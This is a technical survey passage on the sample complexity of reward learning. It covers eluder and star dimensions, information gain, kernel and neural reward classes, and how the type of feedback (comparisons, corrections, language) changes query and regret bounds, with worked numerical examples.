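### Star number and threshold dimension

For yes/no rewards, the eluder dimension can be much larger than the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose responses have quality scores from 1 to 1,000. For each score, one candidate accepts that score and all higher ones, and a further candidate, f*, rejects everything. If we query the scores from lowest to highest, then at each score the candidate with its cut-off there disagrees with f*, although the two agree on all lower scores. The eluder dimension is therefore 1,000, while the logarithm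 of the number of candidates is about 10 bits.

The star number's stricter definition requires each candidate to differ from f* at its own input and agree with it at all the others, including later ones. For cut-offs, the star number is only 2. If f* has its cut-off at 500, moving the cut-off to 499 changes only the label of score 499, and moving it to 501 changes only the label of score 500. Any larger move also changes one of these two labels.

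The star number is 1,023 in the earlier class of 1,024 rewards that each accept one response. For any reward f* in the class, each other reward differs from f* on exactly one of the 1,023 responses that f* rejects. A learner also needs 1,023 yes/no questions in the worst case. Li and colleagues recount that the star number determines how many labels a learner needs when it chooses its questions from a pool of unlabelled examples.

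The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input is paired with a candidate that agrees with f* on all earlier inputs and disagrees on its own and all later ones. It is 1,000 for the cut-offs. It is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, so it shows whether a learner can bound its mistakes when an adversary picks the inputs.

Li and colleagues prove that for yes/no rewards, with M the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension,

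M ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4^M.

The lower bound holds because every sequence that counts towards the star number or the threshold dimension is also an eluder sequence. For the upper bound, suppose every two inputs in an eluder sequence are connected by a line, which is red if the earlier input's candidate agrees with f* at the later input and blue if it disagrees. By Ramsey's theorem, any 4^k inputs include k whose connecting lines all have the same colour. These k inputs count towards the star number if the lines are red and towards the threshold dimension if they are blue. For example, any six inputs include three whose connecting lines have the same colour, so a class with eluder dimension 6 has M of at least 3. The upper bound can't be improved from exponential to polynomial in M, because for every N there is a class with eluder dimension N in which M is at most of order log N.

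| Reward class | Log₂ of class size | VC dimension | Star number | Threshold dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 rewards, each accepting one response | 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 2 | 1,023 |
| Cut-offs on 1,000 scores | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parities of 20 attributes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, responses have 20 yes/no attributes, and each candidate accepts a response if it has an even number of the attributes in a particular subset. There are about a million candidates, but the eluder dimension is only 20. Writing them as weighted sums of known features would take at least 1,023 features, so the eluder dimension can be small even when a class has no compact linear form. The eluder dimension can also be much larger than the number of parameters, as it is for some neural networks.

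### An algorithm that chooses its questions

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, use the eluder dimension to limit how many questions a person must answer. The person labels an action in a given state as good or bad, with some random errors. An action is truly good if the person calls it good more than half the time. The learner has a class of candidate response models, each of which gives the probability of the label "good" for every state and action. It works as follows:

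1. The agent explores the environment without any reward. It favours states and actions it has rarely tried, and records what it visits.
2. For each time step of an episode, the learner forms a pool of the recorded states and actions. It considers all pairs of candidate models that nearly agree on the questions already on its list, finds the item in the pool where two such models differ most, and adds that item to the list.
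3. It repeats step 2 until the list is long enough, and then the person labels the whole list in one batch.
4. The learner fits a response model to the labels by least squares, rounds it to the nearest model in a finite set, and treats an action as good if its predicted probability is above 1/2.
5. The agent plans a policy from its recorded experience and the learned reward, without returning to the environment.

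The learner chooses every question before it sees any answers, so it doesn't eliminate candidate models as it goes. The eluder dimension still applies, because it limits how often two models that nearly agree on a list of questions can differ on the next one. Kong and Yang use this to show that the disagreements on the first N chosen questions add up to at most order dim·√N, where dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number, after dividing each by log(1/ε) and letting ε shrink to zero. The largest disagreement in the pool never increases as the list grows, so after N questions it is at most of order dim/√N.

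The theorem also requires a noise margin Δ, which means that the probability of the label "good" is always more than Δ away from 1/2. Once the learner knows this probability to within Δ, it is on the correct side of 1/2 and the learned reward is exactly right. That takes about dim²/Δ² questions per time step. For episodes with H steps, the total is

Õ(H · dim²/Δ²),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms.

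For a linear model with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d. With ten features, ten steps and a person who is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3 and the formula gives about 11,000 questions. With 1,000 features, it gives about 110 million questions. If the person may be right only 55% of the time, the formula gives 400,000 questions for ten features.

The bound on the number of questions doesn't depend on ε, the desired accuracy of the policy, because rounding leaves no error in the reward. The number of exploration episodes still depends on ε. For 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, Kong and Yang's formula gives about 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, but these episodes don't need labels.

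The margin is a strong assumption. If responses vary continuously from clearly good to clearly bad, and people's judgements vary continuously with them, people must call some borderline responses good half the time. Then Δ is zero and the bound is infinite. The assumption is more plausible for tasks with a clear outcome, such as Kong and Yang's example of a robot doing a backflip.

In their simulations of a small environment with a linear reward, their learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while one that didn't choose its questions needed about 200. With Δ = 0.05, about 150 questions were enough to come within 0.01. The factor 1/Δ² alone is 400 in that case, so the theorem's bound is much larger than the number of questions needed.

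### Comparisons instead of labels

Because comparisons reveal only reward differences, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, enlarges the reward class to include every candidate reward shifted by any constant within a fixed range. For linear rewards, the constant acts as one more feature, so the eluder dimension barely changes. For other classes, Wang and colleagues prove only an upper bound of order H·dim^1.5/ε, where H is the number of steps and dim is the original class's eluder dimension. With an eluder dimension of 10, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is over 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

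Their method lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on comparisons. The learner first records one trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory τ, the learner checks whether the remaining candidate reward functions nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, a person compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the learner converts the share of votes into a reward difference and drops the candidates that don't fit.

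A trajectory needs comparisons only if two candidates that fit all the earlier answers differ on it. The eluder dimension limits the length of a sequence of such trajectories, so there are at most d̄ of them, where d̄ is the eluder dimension of the enlarged class. Each one needs about d̄/(α²g²) comparisons, where g is the reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into vote shares. The total is of order d̄²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors.

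Suppose there are ten features plus the constant, d̄ is about 11, and g = 0.1. If reward gaps never exceed 1, the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is 0.197 and the formula gives about 310,000 comparisons. If gaps can be as large as 10, the smallest slope is 0.000045 and the formula gives about 6 trillion.

Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable. If people always prefer the better outcome, however small the gap, the vote share jumps from 0 to 1 where the rewards are equal and is flat everywhere else. Wang and colleagues consider three outcomes, A, B and C, which everyone prefers in that order. An agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, it should choose B, and if they are 1, 0 and −0.5, it should gamble. Both sets of rewards fit every comparison of the outcomes, so more comparisons cannot show which choice is right.

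### Asking only when the best action is in doubt

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must act in every round but can decide whether to ask for a comparison. In each round, an adversary picks the situation, and the learner lists every action that is best under at least one surviving candidate. If the list has only one action, that action is optimal and the learner takes it without asking. If the list has several, the learner picks two actions and asks a person to compare them.

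Suppose the best action always beats the others by a reward gap of at least Δ. Whenever the list has two or more actions, some pair of surviving candidates must differ by at least Δ about a comparison between them. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen, and Sekhari and colleagues obtain

regret: Õ(min{√(ATβ), A²β²·dim/Δ}),

queries: Õ(min{T, A³β³·dim²/Δ²}),

where A is the number of actions, dim is the eluder dimension at scale Δ and β grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

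They summarise the number of queries as dim²/Δ², leaving out A and β. With an eluder dimension of 10 and Δ = 0.2, this is 2,500, but the full expression is 20 million if there are two actions and β = 10. That is more than a million rounds, so over T = 1,000,000 the query bound is just T, which a learner also meets by querying every round. The regret bound is still useful, since √(ATβ) is about 4,500, or less than 0.005 per round.

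The dependence on Δ is nearly optimal. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner with worst-case regret of order √(AT) must make at least order A/Δ² queries on some problem. This lower bound doesn't include the eluder dimension, and they conjecture that their upper bound depends on it more strongly than necessary.

The method extends to tasks with H steps by running one copy of the learner for each step, which multiplies both bounds by H. The person compares actions by how well things would go if the person took over afterwards. The learner can therefore do better than the person, since someone who often chooses badly may still recognise the better of two actions. Researchers still use the eluder dimension to study learning from comparisons. For example, *OPRIDE* (2026) uses it to bound how far a policy learned from previously recorded behaviour falls short of the best one.

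### When votes are nearly unanimous

When some responses are much better than others, the vote curve is nearly flat, so large reward gaps are hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 10 loses about one vote in 22,000, and one whose reward is higher by 9 loses about one in 8,100. Distinguishing these two gaps takes thousands of comparisons, even though they differ by one point.

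Let κ be the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs of responses. If rewards lie between −S and S, the gap between two rewards can reach 2S, and κ can grow like e^(2S). At S = 5, κ exceeds 22,000 (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*). Several earlier bounds for linear rewards put the regret at order κd√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With S = 5, d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, κd√T is about 220 million. The regret in one round is at most 2S = 10, so the total can't exceed 10 million and the bound is vacuous.

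In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) show that the usual eluder dimension can't always avoid this problem. They prove that for logistic models, which have the same curve, the dimension can grow exponentially with S when disagreement is measured by how badly a model predicts the outcomes. A bound with this dimension in its main term would then grow exponentially too. But their lower bound on the dimension exceeds the number of features only when S is in the hundreds, so it is too weak to matter in practice at S = 5.

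They solve this by counting only candidates whose predictions are already close to the truth. The eluder dimension of this smaller set is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The bound also needs a term for the rounds before the learner has narrowed the class down that far, and this term contains a factor of e^S. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the extra term can grow in proportion to T, which would make the bound vacuous. A corrected version of the paper by Bakhtiari and colleagues gives a bound for logistic models in which the extra term grows only logarithmically with T.

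Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead change what counts as a disagreement. In their "locally sensitive" eluder dimension, a new pair of responses counts if some candidate predicts the votes on all earlier pairs almost as well as r* does, with a total excess loss of at most ε², and also satisfies

σ′(g) · (g − h)² > ε²

at the new pair. Here g is the true reward gap, h is the candidate's gap and σ′(g) is the slope of the vote curve at g. A candidate that misjudges the gap by 1 scores 0.25 if the true gap is 0, but only 0.000045 if the true gap is 10. A large error about the reward therefore counts for little where it would hardly change the votes. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), with no factor of κ. The transfer eluder dimension makes a similar distinction between feedback and reward for other kinds of feedback.

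Regret is still measured in reward, so the learner has to pay for misjudged gaps somewhere. In the long run, it mostly compares pairs in which both responses are close to the best. Their gap is near zero, where the slope is at its maximum of 1/4, so votes reveal errors in the reward efficiently. Only rounds with a clearly worse response suffer from the flat part of the curve, and the proof collects their cost in a separate term. For linear rewards, the regret is of order

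d√(4T) + κd³,

up to logarithms. The first term matches the known lower bound of order d√T, and κ appears only in the second term, which grows at most logarithmically with T.

The second term can still dominate for a long time. With ten features and S = 5, after a million rounds the first term is 20,000 and the second term is 22 million, which again exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10 million. The bound stops being vacuous after about 2.2 million rounds, but the first term overtakes the second only after about 1.2 trillion. If S = 1, κ is about 9.5 and the first term overtakes the second after about 230,000 rounds. The result removes κ from the long-run rate, but when reward gaps are large, a learner may never run for enough rounds to reach that rate.

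The algorithm behind this bound picks the pair of responses that maximises the sum of their estimated rewards plus its uncertainty about the difference between them, which makes it less likely to compare a response with itself. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, it had lower regret than every rival except a method for kernel rewards, which also avoids κ and performed about equally well. The theorem doesn't explain these results. The linear test had ten features, so the bound's second term would be 9,500 even for S = 1, while regret over 2,000 rounds can't exceed 4,000.

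### Easy problems with a large eluder dimension

A small eluder dimension guarantees efficient learning when the log covering number is also small, but it isn't necessary. Li and colleagues mention several papers that found eluder-based guarantees too loose. They also mention the later decision-estimation coefficient, which its inventors proved to be both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning through interaction. The eluder dimension depends only on the reward class, so it doesn't account for the decisions the learner has to make or the questions it can ask.

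The cut-offs on 1,000 quality scores have eluder dimension 1,000, so a query bound that grows with the square of the dimension would be at least on the order of a million. But a learner that chooses its questions by binary search finds the cut-off in ten if the answers are truthful. A learner that only has to give an acceptable response needs no questions, because the response with the highest score is acceptable whenever any response is.

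## Kernel and neural-network reward classes

Most reward models in use are flexible functions without a short list of known features. For classes of such functions, the measures in the previous sections give values ranging from a few dozen to infinity, often for the same class.

### Infinitely many features

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared exponential kernel equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls smoothly towards 0 as they get further apart. A kernel reward is a weighted sum of similarities to any number of reference inputs. It is also a linear reward with infinitely many features, so the learner limits the length of the weight vector to at most B instead of limiting the number of features.

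This class has infinitely many candidates and an infinite feature dimension. Its VC dimension is also infinite if we use each reward to classify inputs by whether it is positive on them. For any finite set of distinct inputs and any pattern of signs, some weighted sum of similarities produces that pattern, and scaling the sum down to satisfy the limit B doesn't change the signs.

At a given accuracy, though, only finitely many features matter. Suppose B = 1 and the features have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Together, the features after the seventh change the reward of any input by less than 0.01, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 can ignore them. If the sizes fall more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same guarantee requires about 10,000 features.

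### Information gain

Information gain makes this effective number of features precise. For T inputs, it is

log det(I + K/λ),

where K is the T × T table of similarities between the inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ represents the noise in the observations. Up to a constant factor, it measures how much T noisy observations reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. If λ = 1 and the learner observes the same input 1,000 times, the information gain is log 1,001, or about 6.9. If it observes 1,000 inputs with no similarity to one another, the gain is 1,000 · log 2, or 693. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value that any T inputs can give.

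*A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two quantities are closely related for kernel rewards. With λ = (ε/2B)², each new input in an eluder sequence raises the information gain by more than log(3/2), so a sequence of length m requires γ_m > m · log(3/2). The eluder dimension is therefore smaller than the first m for which γ_m ≤ m · log(3/2). In the other direction, any input that raises the gain by more than log 2 can extend an eluder sequence, which gives a lower bound of similar size up to a logarithm. For linear rewards, the upper bound reduces to the determinant inequality of the previous section.

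Closely related complexity measures can lead to very different regret bounds. Huang and colleagues compare two reinforcement learning methods for kernel classes, one with a regret bound based on information gain and the other with a bound based on the eluder dimension. If inputs have three dimensions and the squared feature sizes fall like i^(−20), the first bound grows like T^0.67 and the second like T^1.47. Regret can't grow faster than T, so the second bound is vacuous. Its theorem uses the eluder dimension at an accuracy of order 1/T⁵, where far more features matter.

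### Smooth and rough kernels

How fast γ_T grows depends on how jagged the rewards can be. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, give these rates for inputs with d dimensions:

- For the squared exponential kernel, whose rewards are very smooth, γ_T is at most of order (log T)^(d+1).
- For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher rewards, γ_T is at most of order T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms. A smaller ν means rougher rewards.

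A learner that observes noisy rewards can keep its regret to order √(γ_T · T), and a known lower bound matches this for both kernels up to logarithmic factors. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same order from pairwise preferences. In each round, its algorithm repeatedly queries the pair whose preference is most uncertain, then discards options that are unlikely to be the best. An earlier bound for this problem was of order γ_T · κ²√T, where κ is the largest inverse slope of the vote curve. That bound is vacuous whenever γ_T grows faster than √T, as it does for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 above five dimensions.

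The newer bound avoids that problem but still worsens quickly as the dimension grows. The table uses ν = 2.5 and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Input dimension | Information gain | Regret | Rounds until average regret is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^0.29 | T^0.64 | 630 |
| 5 | T^0.50 | T^0.75 | 10,000 |
| 10 | T^0.67 | T^0.83 | 1 million |
| 20 | T^0.80 | T^0.90 | 10 billion |

Because a lower bound matches these rates, a better algorithm can't remove the dependence on dimension. Only a stronger assumption about the reward can.

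Smoothness is one such assumption. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) argues that the smoothness of the squared exponential kernel effectively overcomes the problem of high dimension, because d appears only as an exponent of log T. This is true as T goes to infinity. Although the constant in front of the rate may be tiny, the rate alone guarantees nothing for 20 dimensions and a million rounds, because (log T)^21 is then about 10^24, while the information gain can't exceed 693,000 if λ = 1.

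Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that, for kernel rewards, the locally sensitive eluder dimension from the previous section is also at most of order γ_T. Their regret bound then becomes γ_T√T plus a term of order κγ_T³. For Matérn kernels, the second term grows more slowly than the first only if ν is above 3d/2. In 20 dimensions, this requires ν above 30, which means an extremely smooth reward.

### Counting a network's parameters

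For neural networks, the simplest measure of class size is the number of bits in the weights, which Joshi and colleagues use as an upper bound on log |R|. At 32 bits per parameter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters has log |R| of at most 2.6 × 10^11 bits. For an error of 10%, the generic formula gives 2.6 × 10^12 demonstrations, ignoring constant factors. A million people each writing one demonstration a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 15 years.

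A dataset of 100 million demonstrations would be about 26,000 times too small. That much data would guarantee 10% only for a model with at most about 312,000 parameters. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 only halves the number of demonstrations required.

Different weights can also produce the same function, so the parameter count overstates the number of distinct rewards. For example, reordering the units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the output. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! orderings, but counting them as one saves only about 43,000 bits per layer, which is negligible next to 2.6 × 10^11.

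This does not prove that large reward models need trillions of examples. Chakraborty and Ma's lower bound of order log |R| holds for the hardest classes of a given size, and nothing shows that the networks people train are among them. A trained network may also compress to far fewer bits than its raw weights take up, and other bounds make use of this.

### The eluder dimension of one ReLU unit

The eluder dimension doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, so it might seem more promising. But it can be enormous even for the smallest building block of a network. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues study the rewards that a single unit can represent,

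r(x) = relu(w·x + b), with |w|² + b² ≤ R²,

for inputs x with d entries and length at most 1. Here R is a limit on the size of the weights, not the reward class. They prove that the star number, and therefore also the eluder dimension, is at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved this result independently. For d = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 5^10, or about 9.8 million. Yet the unit has only 21 parameters, and before the ReLU its output is linear in 21 features. The eluder dimension of that linear class is of order 21 · log(1/ε), or about 63 ignoring constants.

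The proof hides a small peak in one of many places. Choose directions u of length 1 so that any two are at least 26 degrees apart, which keeps u·v at or below 0.9 for any two of them. For each direction, take the candidate

r_u(x) = ½ · relu(u·x − 0.9).

The candidate reward for direction u gives u a reward of 0.05 and every other chosen direction a reward of 0. If the reference reward f* is 0 everywhere, then among the chosen directions, each candidate differs from f* only at its own, as the star number requires.

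The remaining step is to count how many such directions fit. Only 13 fit on a circle. In higher dimensions, the inputs within 26 degrees of a given direction make up a tiny share of the sphere. Once no more directions fit, these regions cover the whole sphere, so there must be a huge number of them. In 20 dimensions, at least 5^10 directions fit.

The usual upper bound for linear rewards fails here because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Li and colleagues show that if the ReLU is replaced by a function with slope between μ and 1, the eluder dimension is at most of order (d/μ²) · log(R/ε). With 21 features, this bound is about 6,300 before constants if the slope on the negative side is 0.1, and infinite if that slope is 0.

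A learner that gets random examples has a much easier task. At accuracy 0.05, the natural logarithm of the covering number for this class is at most about 85. With δ = 0.01, the generic formula gives a sample size of about 1,800 for learning the reward to within 0.05 on 95% of inputs. The hidden peaks take up so little of the space that a learner can miss them and still be accurate almost everywhere. The eluder dimension is large because a learner that searches for the best input may choose inputs exactly where a peak might be.

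The peaks in this example are also low, so a learner that never finds one loses only 0.05 per round. With R = 1, the lower bound for peaks of height 0.2 is 9, because a unit with small weights can't make a peak both high and narrow. With R = 4, the bound for the same height is 9.8 million again. The result is therefore a serious problem for networks with large weights but gives only a weak bound for those with small ones. Theorems that assume a finite eluder dimension, as *OPRIDE* does, don't distinguish these cases.

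### Very wide networks as kernels

One way around this problem is to assume a network so wide that it acts like a kernel model. If each layer has enough units, training can fit the data while hardly changing each weight, so the output is almost linear in the weight changes. The features are the derivatives of the initial network's output with respect to its weights, and the resulting kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. There is one feature per weight, but many features may matter little for the inputs the learner meets.

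Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, use this idea for a learner that shows a person two options per round and sees which one they prefer. The first option is the one the network rates highest. The second maximises the network's rating plus a bonus for uncertainty about its difference from the first. The number of relevant directions enters through the effective dimension,

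d̃ = log det(I + (s/λ)H),

where s is the smallest slope of the vote curve and H combines the feature differences for all pairs of options available over T rounds. This is an information gain for comparisons. The regret is of order

(√d̃/s + B√(λ/s)) · √(T·d̃),

where B limits the size of the true reward as the kernel measures it. If d̃ grows more slowly than √T, the average regret goes to zero.

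Rewards lie between −1 and 1 in this setting, so s can be as low as 0.105. With d̃ = 100 and a million rounds, the first part of the bound is about 950,000, while the largest possible regret is 2 million. With d̃ = 1,000, it is 9.5 million, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem doesn't show that d̃ will be small, and Kayal and colleagues warn that the information gain of neural tangent kernels can grow faster than √T. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of effective dimension for answers that arrive late, so whether that dimension is small matters there too.

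The assumption about width is even more demanding. Verma and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation by a constant times

m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L³ · (T/λ)^(4/3),

where m is the width and L is the number of layers of weights. In the experiments of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, these neural methods ran for 2,000 rounds with two hidden layers of width 50 and λ = 1. If we set the constant to 1, the error bound is about 700,000, for rewards that lie between −1 and 1. Bringing it below 0.1 would take a width of about 10^47.

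In tests on squared and cosine rewards with five features and five options, Verma and colleagues still found lower regret with networks of width 50 than with linear methods. But they recomputed the features from the current weights during training, whereas the theory fixes them at the start, so their success isn't evidence that the networks behaved like fixed kernels. A reward model built by adjusting all the weights of a language model departs from the theory in the same way, and its layers are typically thousands of units wide, far below 10^47.

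### Guarantees for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for ordinary deep networks trained on comparisons. They don't assume that the true reward is itself a network of the chosen size. Instead, it has to be smooth, and a larger network approximates it more closely but also has more freedom to fit noise. With the best balance between the two, the squared error of the learned reward falls like

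N^(−β/(d+2β)),

up to logarithms, where N is the number of comparisons, d is the input dimension and β measures smoothness. For d = 10 and β = 1, the rate is N^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. For an input with 4,096 entries, halving it takes 2^4,098 times as much.

These figures concern the error of the reward function. The regret from choosing the response with the highest learned reward depends on how clear people's preferences are. Luo and colleagues express this through a margin condition, which limits the share of prompts on which the best response wins only narrowly. For any t below 1/2, the best response may win against a given alternative with probability below 1/2 + t on at most a share

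c · t^(α/(1−α))

of prompts. With c = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, the best response can win less than 60% of the time on at most 10% of prompts. The regret is then of the order of the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). In the ten-dimensional example, halving the regret bound takes about 69 billion times as much data without a margin condition. As α approaches 1, where close calls disappear, the factor falls to 4,096.

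The margin condition is plausible when one answer is clearly the best. It fails when many prompts have several equally good answers, because each wins half the time against the others. Such ties are common in open-ended writing and mathematical proofs. The theorem that doesn't assume the margin condition still applies, but with the slower rate.

The bound also assumes that responses come from a fixed, finite list A and that the data cover comparisons between them well enough. It contains the factor √|A|/κ_Λ, where κ_Λ measures coverage and is at most 2/(|A| − 1), even if the data include every pair equally often. With 1,000 possible responses, the factor is at least about 15,800. A language model can write vastly more responses than that, and most never appear in any comparison, so the assumption doesn't hold in practice for its reward model.

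Luo and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten-dimensional inputs and two possible actions. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose, as the theory predicts, but it was almost equally low across a wide range of sizes. Regret increased when they replaced some of the comparisons with ones in which either action was almost equally likely to be preferred.

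The networks in these tests were far smaller than the theorem requires. For β = 1 and this amount of data, the required width is 45,600 and the required depth is about 43,000, while the experiment on unclear preferences used a width of 64 and a depth of 4. If we apply only the random-error part of the theory to the small network, with the unstated constant set to 1, the bound on the gap between measured and true log-likelihood is about ten times the largest possible gap, so it is uninformative. The theory therefore matches the general pattern in the experiments but not the accuracy that small networks reach, and researchers have to measure the accuracy of real reward models.

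Norm-based bounds, which Luo and colleagues mention but don't use, depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number. The kernel bounds above already do this through B. But in a deep network, the amplification from each layer multiplies. If each of 32 layers can double the length of its input, the network can stretch a small difference between two responses by a factor of 4.3 billion. A bound that contains this product can be as vacuous as one that counts parameters. Such a bound is useful only if the layers barely amplify their inputs, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

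## How the type of feedback changes the bound

Most of the measures so far depend only on the reward class, but the amount of feedback needed to learn a class also depends on the type of feedback. For example, a teacher can mark a proof "wrong", circle the first mistake or write out the correction. The student needs a very different number of attempts in each case, even though the set of possible proofs is the same.

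### Learning from text without seeing the reward

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that never observes a reward. In each round it takes an action, such as recommending a film, and receives a piece of text. A hypothesis η is also a piece of text, such as "the user enjoys recent fantasy films". It determines both the reward of every action and how likely each possible reply is. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and has two tools:

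- A reward mapping turns each hypothesis η into a reward function r_η.
- A verifier takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.

The verifier scores each hypothesis by how well it fits the feedback, not by whether the action was good. For example, suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner calls heads and the reply is "match", the verifier gives a loss of 1 to the hypothesis of 0 and a loss of 0 to the other two. If the reply is "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails", a good verifier can penalise the hypothesis of 0.5.

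### The transfer eluder dimension

The ordinary eluder dimension uses rewards to judge both whether two candidates agree on earlier inputs and whether they differ on the next one. The transfer eluder dimension uses feedback for the first judgement. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … such that, at each position i, some pair of hypotheses η and η′ satisfies

Σ_{j<i} (E[ℓ(a_j, O, η)] − ℓ_min(a_j)) ≤ ε² and |r_η(a_i) − r_η′(a_i)| > ε,

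where the same tolerance, of at least the chosen ε, applies along the whole sequence. O is the feedback that η′ would produce, and ℓ_min is the lowest average loss of any hypothesis on that feedback. So η explains the earlier feedback almost perfectly, yet the two hypotheses disagree about the reward of the next action. If the feedback is random text, it never separates the hypotheses and the dimension is infinite.

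Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one if the feedback is discriminative, meaning that for some constant C, the squared difference between two hypotheses' rewards is always at most C times the excess loss in the formula. Once the loss is multiplied by C, any two hypotheses that nearly agree on the earlier feedback also nearly agree on the earlier rewards, so every sequence that counts towards the transfer eluder dimension also counts towards the ordinary one. If the feedback is a star rating whose average is the reward, and the loss is the squared error in predicting it, then C is 1 and the two dimensions are equal.

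Pairwise comparisons are not discriminative because they cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. If the class contains two reward functions that differ by 0.2 everywhere, the transfer eluder dimension at ε = 0.1 is infinite, even though the difference does not change which action is best.

### Four kinds of feedback on one class

In the main example of Xu and colleagues, a solution has L steps and each step has n options. The only correct sequence of steps has reward 1, and every other sequence has reward 0. With ten steps and 20 options, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, candidates. This is a larger version of the earlier class in which each reward gives 1 to a single response. The class has a VC dimension of 1 and a log-cardinality of 43 bits, whatever the feedback.

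| Feedback on an attempt | Transfer eluder dimension | With L = 10 and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | order n^L | about 10 trillion |
| Position of the first error | order n·L | about 200 |
| Correction of the first error | order L | about 10 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

The reply "wrong" eliminates only one sequence out of 10 trillion, so the learner may need far more attempts than the counting lower bound of 44.

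A reply that the first error is at step 1 eliminates all 512 billion sequences that start with that step. If the first error is at step 4, the first three steps are correct and the learner can rule out one option for the fourth. A learner that settles the steps in order makes at most 19 errors at each step, or 190 in total.

A correction eliminates all the wrong options for a step at once, so each reply settles at least one more step, and ten replies are enough. A full demonstration leaves only one candidate.

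Marking every step right or wrong can be as informative as a demonstration. In another example from Xu and colleagues, each step has two options, so a mark of "wrong" reveals the right one. With 20 steps, one set of marks identifies the correct sequence out of about a million. The designed tasks for linear rewards were efficient for the same reason, since each demonstration revealed one choice for every state.

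The 10 trillion in the first row depends on the reward being all or nothing. If the learner received the number of correct steps, it could change one step at a time and see whether the score rose or fell. It would need fewer than 200 attempts, about as many as when it is told the position of the first error, even though the feedback is only a number.

### One label for many steps

The same distinction matters when a learner works from recorded episodes that each have a single label. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that labeling only the total reward of an episode has no inherent statistical disadvantage compared with labeling every step, provided the data cover the relevant actions well. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that it multiplies the number of episodes needed by H, the number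 of steps. They prove that order H⁴/ε² episodes are necessary and, up to logarithms, sufficient when coverage is good.

Ren and Xie prove that if the label only shows whether all H steps in an episode succeeded, a learner may need order 2^H episodes, even with good coverage and a deterministic environment. For 20 steps, that is about a million episodes, ignoring constant factors. An episode with 19 successful steps gets the same label as one with none, whereas the total number of successful steps would distinguish them.

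A learner that has to explore can also need many more episodes if it sees only the total reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps and known transitions, in which the reward is a function of a weighted sum of d features. On the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees a reward after each step, but it needs a number exponential in d if it sees only the total.

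Chen and colleagues also show that this can't happen when one fixed distribution over states and actions covers everything that any policy in the class visits, up to a factor C_cov. A learner that sees only each episode's total reward then needs at most on the order of C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d now measures the size of the function classes. With C_cov = 100, d = 10, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

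### Extracting more from the same text

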